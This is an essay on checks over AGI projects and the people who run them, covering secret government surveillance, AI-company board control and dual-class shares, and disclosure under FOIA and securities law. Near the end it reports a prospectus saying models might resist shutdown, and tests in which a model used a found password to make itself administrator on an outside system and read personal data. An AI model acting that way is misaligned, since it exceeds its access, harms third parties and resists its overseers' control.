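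The National Security Agency's collection of phone records shows how this can work in practice. After the attacks of September 2001, the agency began gathering records of Americans' calls (who called whom, when and for how long) on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and at that time normally heard only the government's side, approved the collection. The Patriot Act let investigators demand records that were "relevant" to an investigation. As Dwarkesh Patel recounts, the government argued that every phone record in the country was relevant because some might be useful in a future investigation. The judges kept renewing their approval, but none wrote an opinion explaining the legal basis until 2013.

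Congress extended that part of the Patriot Act in 2010 and 2011, although many members didn't know how the court was reading it. Senator Ron Wyden, who did know, asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing in March 2013 whether the agency collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly", and Wyden couldn't contradict him without revealing classified information.

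On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published one of the court's orders, which the contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. Because the order was addressed to a Verizon subsidiary that served the American Civil Liberties Union, the ACLU could finally show standing to sue. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorised the programme. On 2 June Barack Obama signed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies and required the agency to get a court's approval for specific searches. Bulk collection stopped that November, nearly two and a half years after the leak.

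The courts and Congress did repair the programme, using powers they already had. But by then it had run under court approval for seven years, through two presidential elections. George W. Bush began it and Obama continued it, so electing a president from the other party in 2008 didn't change it. The country could wait that long for a repair because the agency wasn't using the records to stop Congress from legislating. A president who used AGI against his critics in Congress might leave it unable to pass a repair.

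### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to become secret by default, even if a private company runs it. Its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a shutdown, so they would conceal each new system for longer while using it to speed up their own research. Because AI would do much of that research, fewer employees would need to know than in earlier secret projects at technology companies. He imagines a few dozen people responsible for judging whether the system can be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials reading their reports.

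He thinks the company would tell the president even if its leaders had bad motives, which would make the official with the most power to enforce the law a party to the secret. If they hid the system and an employee exposed it, the president might close the project. If they had already asked for his help keeping it out of Chinese hands, he would see the employee as a traitor. The president would also be a poor judge of the company's safety claims, and he wouldn't want to consult many outside experts because each one might leak.

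The questions this group would settle in private include whether the AI should ever lie, whether anybody should track who uses it for what, and which side it should take if the company and the government come into conflict. Kokotajlo used to think the answer was for good people to get to AGI first. He now thinks even good people would be tempted. For instance, they might worry about standing trial for reckless decisions made along the way, and ask their AI how to avoid it.

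He also used to worry that openness would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they'll race as hard as they can regardless, and that China would find out by spying, as the Soviet Union did in the 1940s, so secrecy would mostly hide the work from the American public. He wants companies to publish the scores of their best internal systems, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to them, and publish a case for their safety that employees are free to criticise. The systems' weights would stay secret.

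Openness would help outsiders observe the project much more than it would help them remove the people in charge. Kokotajlo concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions, though more people would join the debate. Publishing test scores also wouldn't show who was using the system, or for what. His claim that openness has few downsides is weaker than his claim that secrecy is dangerous, since a published result is more useful to a rival than a spy's partial knowledge, and he says he isn't confident of any of this. Anthropic has announced models that it wouldn't release generally, which is some evidence against his prediction of secrecy, but a company could do that while keeping a better model secret.

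The rules would also be hard to apply to a state. He suggests regulation or executive orders, and a president can revoke an executive order as easily as issue one.

### Amodei's proposals for the state

Amodei begins with the slowness of Congress, which he compares to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He worries that someone could use AI to seize power, quickly or secretly, by routes that existing law doesn't cover. His essay makes four proposals about the state:

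- Fully autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, should answer to courts, legislation and senior officers. Judges or a legal panel might hold an "off switch", or developers might train the weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate authority.
- The government should not use such weapons inside the United States at all, even for policing.
- Congress should stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk from private companies and analysing it for domestic surveillance.
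- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

The data proposal fills a gap in the 2015 reform, which limited what the agency could demand from phone companies but didn't stop the government from buying data. The right to AI advice would help a small firm against a regulator with thousands of automated lawyers. It wouldn't give the firm evidence that the regulator had classified, and the firm would need to know which AI it was facing.

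The off switch is the most interesting idea because it could work without the people who now enforce court orders. Davidson worried that an army trained to obey judges could carry out a judicial coup. A judge with an off switch could stop the weapons but not deploy them, which avoids most of that danger. But the defence department would have to install the switch and leave it connected, and the department answers to the president.

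Amodei isn't neutral. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons when he published these proposals, which would write parts of the company's position into law. But they would bind its competitors too.

### Checks that cover the use of force

Defenders of a state project can reply that checks on the state are slow but exist in law and cover the use of force. The 1878 Posse Comitatus Act restricts the army's role in domestic law enforcement. A court can order the government to release a prisoner, and Congress can refuse to pay for a weapon. No corporate check is comparable. If a company acquired an army, its shareholders would have no established way to make the army stand down. The bomb and the phone records both support this defence up to a point, since in each case Congress put the misused power under a narrower law once the public knew about it.

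Nationalising an AI company wouldn't add courts and the legislature as checks, because the company is already subject to them. It would remove an independent party that can sue and go to the press, and it would give the president a reason to hide the project's failures instead of investigating them. Judge Lin heard lawyers for both sides and suspended the sanctions in her case 17 days after Anthropic sued, whereas the surveillance court heard only the government's side and approved the phone records programme for seven years.

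Checks on the government's use of force would also weaken as machines replaced soldiers, who can refuse an unlawful order. The Posse Comitatus Act would then need something like Amodei's off switch to back it up.

Truman signed the act that took atomic energy away from his own army, and Obama signed the one that ended bulk collection. Neither case shows how well these checks work against a president determined to keep his power, who is more likely in a country whose leader has already begun to weaken its courts and elections. Such a president could veto a bill that took away his control of an AGI project, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto.

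## Can shareholders and boards check the head of an AI company?

Legally, a chief executive is easier to remove than any president. Shareholders elect a company's directors, who appoint the chief executive. In Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies, the board can usually dismiss him immediately without giving a reason. He has no formal veto over the board, as a president has over bills that limit his power. In the leading AI companies, though, the head of the company or his close colleagues often choose the directors, and when one board dismissed its chief executive, he was back within five days.

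### What directors owe, and to whom

A company's directors and chief executive owe it a duty of care, which mostly means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first. Judges rarely second-guess directors who were informed and had no personal stake in a decision, so a board that read the safety reports and approved a dangerous model anyway would probably have little to fear from a shareholder lawsuit.

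Directors have a legal duty to oversee their company. In 2015, contaminated ice cream from the Texas company Blue Bell killed three people, and a shareholder sued the directors. Delaware's supreme court let the case go ahead in 2019 because the board had no procedure for hearing about food safety, even though the company made only food. By analogy, the directors of an AI lab might be liable if they never asked who could use its best model unmonitored. But the shareholder sued after the deaths, and he sought money for Blue Bell itself, because the law treats careless oversight as a wrong to the company.

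That limits what these duties can do about an abuse of power. A chief executive who secretly made his company's models loyal to himself would breach his duty of loyalty, because he'd be using company property for himself. But suppose he gave a president unmonitored access to the best model in return for friendly regulation, and no court could find the deal illegal. The shareholders would be richer and have no reason to sue, and corporate law doesn't let the president's opponents sue over the harm to them.

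Becoming a public benefit corporation changes less than the name suggests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware's statute, however, directors owe no duty to the people who stand to benefit from such a purpose, and only shareholders can sue them for neglecting it. In a listed company, those shareholders need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, which was about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offer price. A moderately rich investor could therefore bring such a case, but a person harmed by the company's model could not without owning enough shares. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit is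 costly.

### How a founder can own a tenth of a company and win every vote

Shareholders can replace directors only if they have the votes, and many technology companies issue dual-class shares, which give the founders' class more votes per share. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *f* of the company in shares with *k* votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share. The founder's share of the votes is

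*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*)

If the head of a company owns a fraction *f* of its shares, each with *k* votes, and every other share has one vote, he has a majority when *f* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). Fortune (2026) gives ten or 20 votes a share as the usual numbers. With ten, he needs just over one-eleventh of the company, or about 9.1%. With 20, he needs just over one twenty-first, or about 4.8%.

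| Founder's share of the equity | Votes at 10 per share | Votes at 20 per share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 34.5% | 51.3% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 69.0% |
| 13% | 59.9% | 74.9% |
| 20% | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| 42% | 87.9% | 93.5% |

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and controls 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). He can therefore win a majority vote even if every other shareholder opposes him.

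Alphabet, Google's parent, also has a third class of shares with no votes, which further reduces the stake needed for control. These make up a little under half of its stock. If the founders held all the ten-vote shares, they would need only about 5% of the whole company for a majority. In practice, a few other people hold some of those shares, and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have a little over half of the votes. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, could lose his job if he displeased them, so the head of Google does face a check, though from two people whom nobody can vote out.

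Elon Musk's position at SpaceX, which now includes his AI company xAI, is stronger still. When SpaceX filed for its stock-market listing in May 2026, Musk had 12.3% of the one-vote shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026). Those figures imply he owned about half of the company. Fortune (2026) reported on a letter from pension fund officials that put him at 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity. Under either estimate, he could sell most of his shares and still outvote everyone else.

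Even if public shareholders outvoted Musk, they could not remove him as chief executive or chairman. Only holders of the ten-vote shares can do that, so, as the letter complained, removing him would require his own vote. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk, quoted in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, called this "not common", because boards usually keep the power to dismiss a chief executive. In 2024 Musk wrote that he wanted only about a quarter of the votes at Tesla, his car company, which has one class of share: "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned."

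A shareholder without votes can still sue. In January 2024 a man who had owned nine Tesla shares persuaded a Delaware judge to cancel Musk's pay package, worth about $56 billion. Tesla's shareholders then voted to move the company's legal home to Texas, and in December 2025 Delaware's supreme court restored the package. SpaceX had already moved to Texas, which since 2025 has allowed companies to stop anyone with less than 3% of the shares from suing on the company's behalf. At SpaceX, 3% of the shares is worth tens of billions of dollars.

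Defenders of dual-class shares say they let founders think about the long term. A founder nobody can outvote could delay a profitable model because he thought it unsafe, but he could also ignore shareholders who were right. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting activists who had tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The activists had noticed the problem but didn't have the votes to make Meta act on it.

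### Five days at OpenAI

Sam Altman had no shares that gave him control of OpenAI when its board dismissed him on Friday 17 November 2023. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a profit-making subsidiary. Its directors had a duty to pursue its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and investors elected none of them. On paper, it is hard to give a board more freedom to act against a chief executive.

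OpenAI's board had six members, and four of them voted to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The four also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that day. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

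Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied the computers it ran on, heard the news shortly before the public did. It had no board seat and couldn't overrule the directors, but over the weekend it joined other investors in pressing for Altman's return. Talks to bring him back failed on Sunday night, when the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, to replace Murati. Press reports said that the directors had also approached Dario Amodei about taking the job and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he had declined. Within hours of Shear's appointment, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at Microsoft.

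In a letter published on Monday, the staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They said Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, and claimed the board had told the company's leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The staff were loyal to Altman, and they also had a good deal of money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and few people expected the sale to go ahead if he left.

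The board gave in late on Tuesday. Altman came back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary. Microsoft got a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up the following July.

Toner explained the decision on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. By then, the law firm WilmerHale had reported to OpenAI's new board on its investigation. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or finances. It found that the old board had been within its rights, but that Altman's conduct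 didn't require his removal. He rejoined the board in March 2024.

These accounts are compatible, and either way the directors had very little to go on. They relied on the chief executive for information about the company, and their main complaint was that he had withheld it. They dismissed him anyway, with full legal authority, but lost because OpenAI's value lay in employees who could leave and in computers that belonged to Microsoft. Refusing to explain themselves made it worse, since most of the staff couldn't tell whether the dismissal was principled or the result of a quarrel. The board might have won if it had chosen a better successor and explained its decision better in public.

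### The OpenAI Foundation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation in which the non-profit would hold shares but no longer have control. It dropped the plan to end the non-profit's control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states. They let a revised plan go ahead that October.

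The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, came out with about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, and Microsoft with about 27%. The Foundation also has special rights that don't depend on its stake:

- It appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, and may not weigh it against profit.
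- The Foundation's safety and security committee, under the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model.
- The company must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to how it is governed.

The committee's power to halt a release is stronger than any power an ordinary shareholder has, but it would not stop the plotter in one of Forethought's scenarios, who uses a model that the company never released. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The agreement required only that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors not sit on the company's board. Altman sits on both boards, so the body that can replace OpenAI's directors includes the man they are supposed to supervise. The Foundation could in theory dismiss him, but its legal position is no stronger than the old board's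 was in 2023.

Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015, gave it tens of millions of dollars, and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued to restore the original bargain, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken their promise to run OpenAI as a charity. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case went on, but offered an early trial. The trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026, and in May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding, so the verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

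Musk wasn't the ideal person to defend that purpose, since he owned a competing AI company and had led a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets a few months before the restructuring. But the case did make some evidence public. Sutskever testified that before the dismissal he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". The public learned this two years after it would have been most useful, and only because Musk had a grudge and could afford the lawyers.

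A stock-market listing could reopen OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general. According to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, OpenAI submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026 without deciding on timing, and it doesn't plan to list before 2027. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made a good valuation difficult, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. If they agreed, the Foundation would lose powers it had held for a year or two and perhaps never used.

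### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2020, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust with the power to elect most of its board. That power comes from a single Class T share, which pays the Trust nothing. The five trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company and to know about subjects such as AI safety and national security. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Trust can't dismiss CEO Dario Amodei directly, so it would have to elect directors who were willing to.

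The listing in November 2026 weakened that power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported that in October the Trust filled four of the board's seven seats, though one was vacant. Head Topics reports that in the listed company the Trust elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three, with the founders holding a majority of those shareholders' votes. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Head Topics says the founders are expected to control. If that's right, the trustees can no longer choose a board majority that the founders oppose, but they can still elect three directors who are independent of the founders.

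Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Stock-exchange rules would normally require independent directors on that committee, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The Trust is a safeguard against the founders, but in this case it has exempted the company from a rule that would have limited them.

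The founders' own power comes from their special Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general votes. Financial Express reports that they also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, roughly 9% of the company at its listing valuation of $1.5 trillion. Ten votes on each of those shares would have put them very close to a bare majority, but their voting power would have fallen as they sold shares or gave them away, and they have promised 80% of their wealth to charity. The weight of the Class F share adjusts whenever the company issues new stock and doesn't fall as they sell, so their control no longer depends on how much of Anthropic they own. That control eventually lapses if fewer than three of them remain.

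Each of Anthropic's seven founders has one vote on how to use that share, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains, so four of them can outvote Amodei, the chief executive. This is a real check on him, and a stronger one than Musk or Zuckerberg faces. But one of the seven is his sister, and the group has stayed together since before the company existed. The vote might stop one founder whose judgement failed, but it would do much less to stop a plan that most of them had convinced themselves was right.

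The Trust can also be overruled. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes an original design in which a supermajority of stockholders could overrule it, with the required supermajority growing as the technology became more powerful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trustees. Outside investors would need the founders to agree, which protects the mission from those investors but not from the company's own staff, and OpenAI's staff defeated its board in 2023.

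Before the listing, critics suspected that the Trust was weak. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the trust agreement wasn't public and warned, with OpenAI in mind, that the people who hold power in an AI company on paper may not hold it in practice. Anthropic could answer part of this criticism by publishing the agreement, but the Trust's real power also depends on what the trustees do when they disagree with the founders and a lot of money is at stake. Mowshowitz notes that the company describes automating its own research as the core of its business and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A trustee who wanted to slow that work would be opposing what the company says it needs to survive.

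### Is ordinary corporate governance enough?

The answer to who could remove the head of each company looks like this at the end of 2026.

| Company | Head | Who can remove him |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | A board that he can replace with his own votes |
| Alphabet | Sundar Pichai | A board that Page and Brin can replace |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | The holders of the ten-vote shares, so in effect Musk |
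| OpenAI | Sam Altman | A board that the Foundation appoints, and that he sits on |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | A board with three directors from the Trust, three elected mainly by the founders, and one whom both sides must accept |

This supports Amodei's January 2026 claim that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate for AI companies. At three of the five companies, ordinary governance barely applies to the people in control, and the other two designed substitutes because their founders didn't trust it either. Anthropic, Amodei's own company, adopted the Class F share after he wrote this. He might reply, correctly, that Anthropic has to resist investors as well as its founders, but the new share only helps with the investors.

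People who think he exaggerates can point to outsiders who constrain a chief executive whatever his board does. Investors are the obvious example, because training AI is so expensive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing, which raised about $117 billion more. A company that needs that much money can't ignore its investors. But their best chance to demand votes was when Anthropic needed their money, and instead they asked for nearly seven times as many shares as it was selling, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. SpaceX raised $75 billion despite the pension officials' letter. Investors who dislike a founder can still sell, which lowers the share price and makes the next round of funding more expensive, but this will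 matter less once an AGI company can fund itself.

Investors also care about different things from the people who fear a seizure of power. In November 2023 they wanted the chief executive back.

Lenders usually have firmer rights than shareholders, since a loan contract can let them demand information and call in the debt. These rights could matter a lot at AI companies, because Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, think most leading labs carry debt, relative to income, that few other industries would tolerate. But a lender may also be a supplier. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, has offered it financing to help pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. A lender in that position wants the company to buy more equipment and run it harder, and would worry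 about a missed payment much sooner than about who had unlogged access to a model.

Insurers have a financial reason to check an AI company, because they pay for the disasters they cover. They can refuse to cover a company that won't let them inspect its controls. But in late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from their corporate policies, and an insurer that has excluded a risk has no further reason to inspect it. Even without exclusions, no policy would be big enough to cover the overthrow of a government, and higher premiums wouldn't deter someone who expected to succeed in overthrowing one.

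The attorneys general have the best record of the four. They are public officials with no stake in OpenAI, and the Foundation still controls the company largely because two states objected to its giving up control. But their leverage came from OpenAI's history as a charity, since an attorney general can act to protect charitable assets. Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no such history, so a state could prosecute them for breaking the law but couldn't bargain over who appoints their directors.

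The most abrupt outside intervention came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it withdrew the models worldwide. No shareholder, lender or trustee can intervene like that. But Hegseth's threats showed that officials can use such powers to get what they want from a company, and a president who wanted private access to a model would be unlikely to protect the public from the company's chief executive.

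AGI would both strengthen and weaken a board's position. OpenAI's directors failed to remove Sam Altman because 700 employees could walk out. If AI did most of the employees' work, a board could dismiss a popular chief executive without losing the company. But Altman's dismissal worked at first because people carried it out: Murati took over, somebody closed his accounts, and he left the building. If AI systems did those jobs and followed the chief executive's instructions, the board's resolution could have no effect. The directors would have to arrange in advance for the systems to follow the board's instructions, and for no one person to control the model's weights. A chief executive who chooses his own directors is unlikely to ask them to do either.

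## Which reveals more about an AGI project: freedom of information law or securities law?

OpenAI's former directors had trouble finding out what was happening inside the company. Outsiders usually know even less, and they depend on what the law makes a company or government disclose. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets people demand records from federal agencies, while securities law makes companies that sell shares to the public describe their business to investors.

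| | Freedom of information law | Securities law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must disclose | Federal executive agencies | Companies whose shares the public can buy |
| What triggers disclosure | A request from anyone | A sale of shares, the end of each quarter and year, and certain events |
| What the holder may withhold | Classified records and eight other categories | Facts that don't matter to investors, some contract terms, classified information |
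| Who enforces it | The requester, by suing | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and shareholders who sue |
| How long it takes | 20 working days by law, often much longer | Four business days for some events; for the largest companies, 40 days after a quarter and 60 after a year |

Securities law would probably reveal more about a listed AI company than FOIA would about a classified government project, because the company has to publish reports whether or not anybody asks. But a company that stays private avoids almost all of these reporting requirements, and an agency doing unclassified work would be easier to find out about. A FOIA request can also turn up a single damaging email, while a report to investors is a summary that the company's lawyers have checked.

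### Requesting government records

Almost anyone in the world can request almost any record that an executive agency holds, as Metcalfe explains in *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*. In principle, a requester could ask for the log of everybody who used a government project's best model last March. But nine exemptions let agencies withhold records, and three of them would cover most of an AGI project's records.

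Exemption 1 covers classified records. According to CSOSA, a federal agency that supervises offenders in Washington, a record must also be "in fact properly classified" to qualify, so a judge can check whether officials had grounds. Judges usually accept a sworn statement from the agency instead of checking. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify a record to hide a crime or an embarrassment, but an official who broke that rule might also be the one who swears the statement.

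Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act covers anything that another statute keeps secret. A 1959 law lets the National Security Agency withhold almost any information about its activities, and the Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapon designs secret from the moment someone works them out. Congress could keep information about AGI secret with a one-paragraph law.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information that an agency gets from someone else. In the leading case, the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Agriculture Department how much individual shops took in food stamps, and a supermarket trade group fought the request. Courts had generally protected such information only if releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019 (Cleary Gottlieb, 2019). The Department of Justice's *Food Mktg.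 Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* explains that information now counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A lab that hands its safety tests to an agency on those terms has a good chance of keeping them from journalists, even if publishing them would not drive away customers. Since 2016 agencies have also had to foresee some harm from releasing a record in order to withhold it, but judges disagree about how much this adds when the secret belongs to a company.

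An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records. In 1975 a journalist asked the CIA about its efforts to stop newspapers reporting on the Glomar Explorer, a ship it had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed, and courts have since accepted that answer when the existence of a record is itself secret. This reply reveals less than a heavily redacted page, which at least shows that there is a project.

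A president could also try to put the project outside FOIA, which covers the White House budget office but not the president's closest advisers. FOIA Advisor (2025) quotes the government arguing that DOGE, the cost-cutting unit, left FOIA's coverage when it moved out of the budget office and began reporting to the White House chief of staff. A judge thought in March 2025 that FOIA probably did cover DOGE because it had so much power of its own, but the government could make the same argument about an AGI project run from the White House.

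### How well the requests work

The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) shows that agencies received a record 1,707,197 requests in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. When officials reviewed records for release, they disclosed them in full 19% of the time, in part 75% of the time, and not at all 6% of the time. Exemption 1 made up only 0.21% of the exemptions they cited.

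These figures are a poor guide to requests about an AGI project. The Department of Homeland Security gets 60% of all requests, many from people who want their own immigration files, and few people ask for classified records. The government had 339,671 overdue requests at the end of the year, 27% more than a year earlier. At the present rate it could answer them in only about 11 weeks, but sensitive requests can take far longer than average. The Pentagon took an average of 195 days just to decide appeals.

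Full-time FOIA staff at 25 large departments and agencies fell 16% in a year, according to *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from OGIS, the office that mediates between requesters and agencies. The news site NOTUS reports that the White House budget office told an environmental group it would need three to five years to produce one political appointee's calendar. The office of the director of national intelligence fired two employees who had released a declassified memo contradicting the administration's claims about a Venezuelan gang. An official there denied any political pressure and said the employees hadn't followed the usual procedure.

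Requesters can still sue, and NOTUS found more than 1,000 FOIA lawsuits in the first 15 months of Trump's second term, against 591 in the same period under Biden. Lawsuits can even get secret records released. In July 2012, after months of trying, Senator Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, persuaded officials to declassify a statement that the surveillance court had at least once found some of the government's collection unconstitutional. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, knew to ask for the ruling only because of that statement, and sued when it didn't get it. The government released most of the opinion in August 2013, by which time Snowden's leaks had made secrecy much harder to defend.

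### What a listed company must tell its investors

A listed company must publish reports without being asked. Before selling shares to the public, it files a registration statement covering its finances, risks and governance. If a material part of the statement is false, the company must compensate the buyers, even if the mistake was honest. It then files an audited report every year and a shorter one each quarter, and the chief executive must personally certify each of these. It must also report some events, such as the chief executive's departure, within four business days.

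Under securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For something that may never happen, the company considers both its probability and the size of the loss. A 1% chance of destroying a $1 trillion business is an expected loss of $10 billion, which a reasonable investor would want to know about. A danger to humanity can therefore be material, but only because shareholders would lose money.

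Even material facts can stay secret. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that silence isn't fraud under the main anti-fraud rule unless it makes the company's other statements misleading. A company that traded private use of a model for friendly regulation may therefore have no duty to disclose the trade if no SEC form requires it and the company has said nothing on the subject.

Companies don't need the SEC's prior permission to black out contract terms that they treat as private and consider immaterial. SEC rules also excuse them from disclosing classified information, so a lab's classified work for the Pentagon could stay hidden under both securities law and FOIA.

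Since 2023, listed companies have had to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers only attacks on the company's own systems, so it sets no deadline for reporting that the company's AI has broken into somebody else's.

Securities law bars private companies from lying to the investors who buy their shares, but it doesn't make them publish anything. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement, and the public saw the document 21 weeks later. A company must publish its drafts at least 15 days before it starts pitching to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and Anthropic filed publicly exactly 15 days before it set a price range. Before that filing, outsiders had relied on press leaks, the company's announcements and, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points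 out, a competitor's registration statement that revealed Anthropic's largest known contract. OpenAI's draft is still confidential.

A listed company can also go private. Twitter stopped filing reports after Musk bought it in October 2022. An AGI company rich enough to buy out its shareholders could do the same, around the time the public most needed to know what it was doing.

### What Anthropic disclosed about safety and control

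Anthropic's registration statement is 335 pages long, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights the most alarming risks. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist being shut down, and that a model that helps build its successor could pass on flaws that are hard to detect. It also admits that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate them properly.

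Some of this is specific. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company delayed training its next base model by more than a month to improve its defences against theft. It also reports that four models got into real computer systems during tests because somebody had left the test environment connected to the internet. One of them found a stored password, made itself an administrator on another organisation's system, and read personal data. Anthropic had already announced similar breaches in July, so investors weren't the first to hear, and it didn't name the organisations. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* reports a more worrying admission for anyone who hopes to be warned in time. The company's measures of its own progress lag behind events, so it might not notice a sharp acceleration until afterwards.

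CBS treats these passages as a stark warning, whereas Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down and mentioned extinction as briefly as it could. Both readings are fair, because a risk section is partly a legal defence, and shareholders who have been warned find it harder to sue. But companies do get into trouble for describing something as merely possible after it has happened. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network had exposed users' data, and its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risks hadn't materially changed. An appeals court let shareholders sue, and Alphabet settled for $350 million. The risk of a similar lawsuit may be why Anthropic described its breaches at all.

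Securities law is better at revealing who controls a company. Most of what outsiders know about Musk's votes at SpaceX and the founders' votes at Anthropic comes from securities filings, though these need careful reading. On the cover of its filing, Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, but doesn't mention that the founders are expected to have a say over one of those directors.

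The insiders in CBS's account of the risks are employees who steal data or are pressured to hand it over. A different risk is that a chief executive uses the best model for himself, which he has little reason to disclose in his own prospectus. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, proposes a second prospectus covering the risks to people other than investors. Lawmakers have already begun to require something like it.

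### Laws written for AI developers

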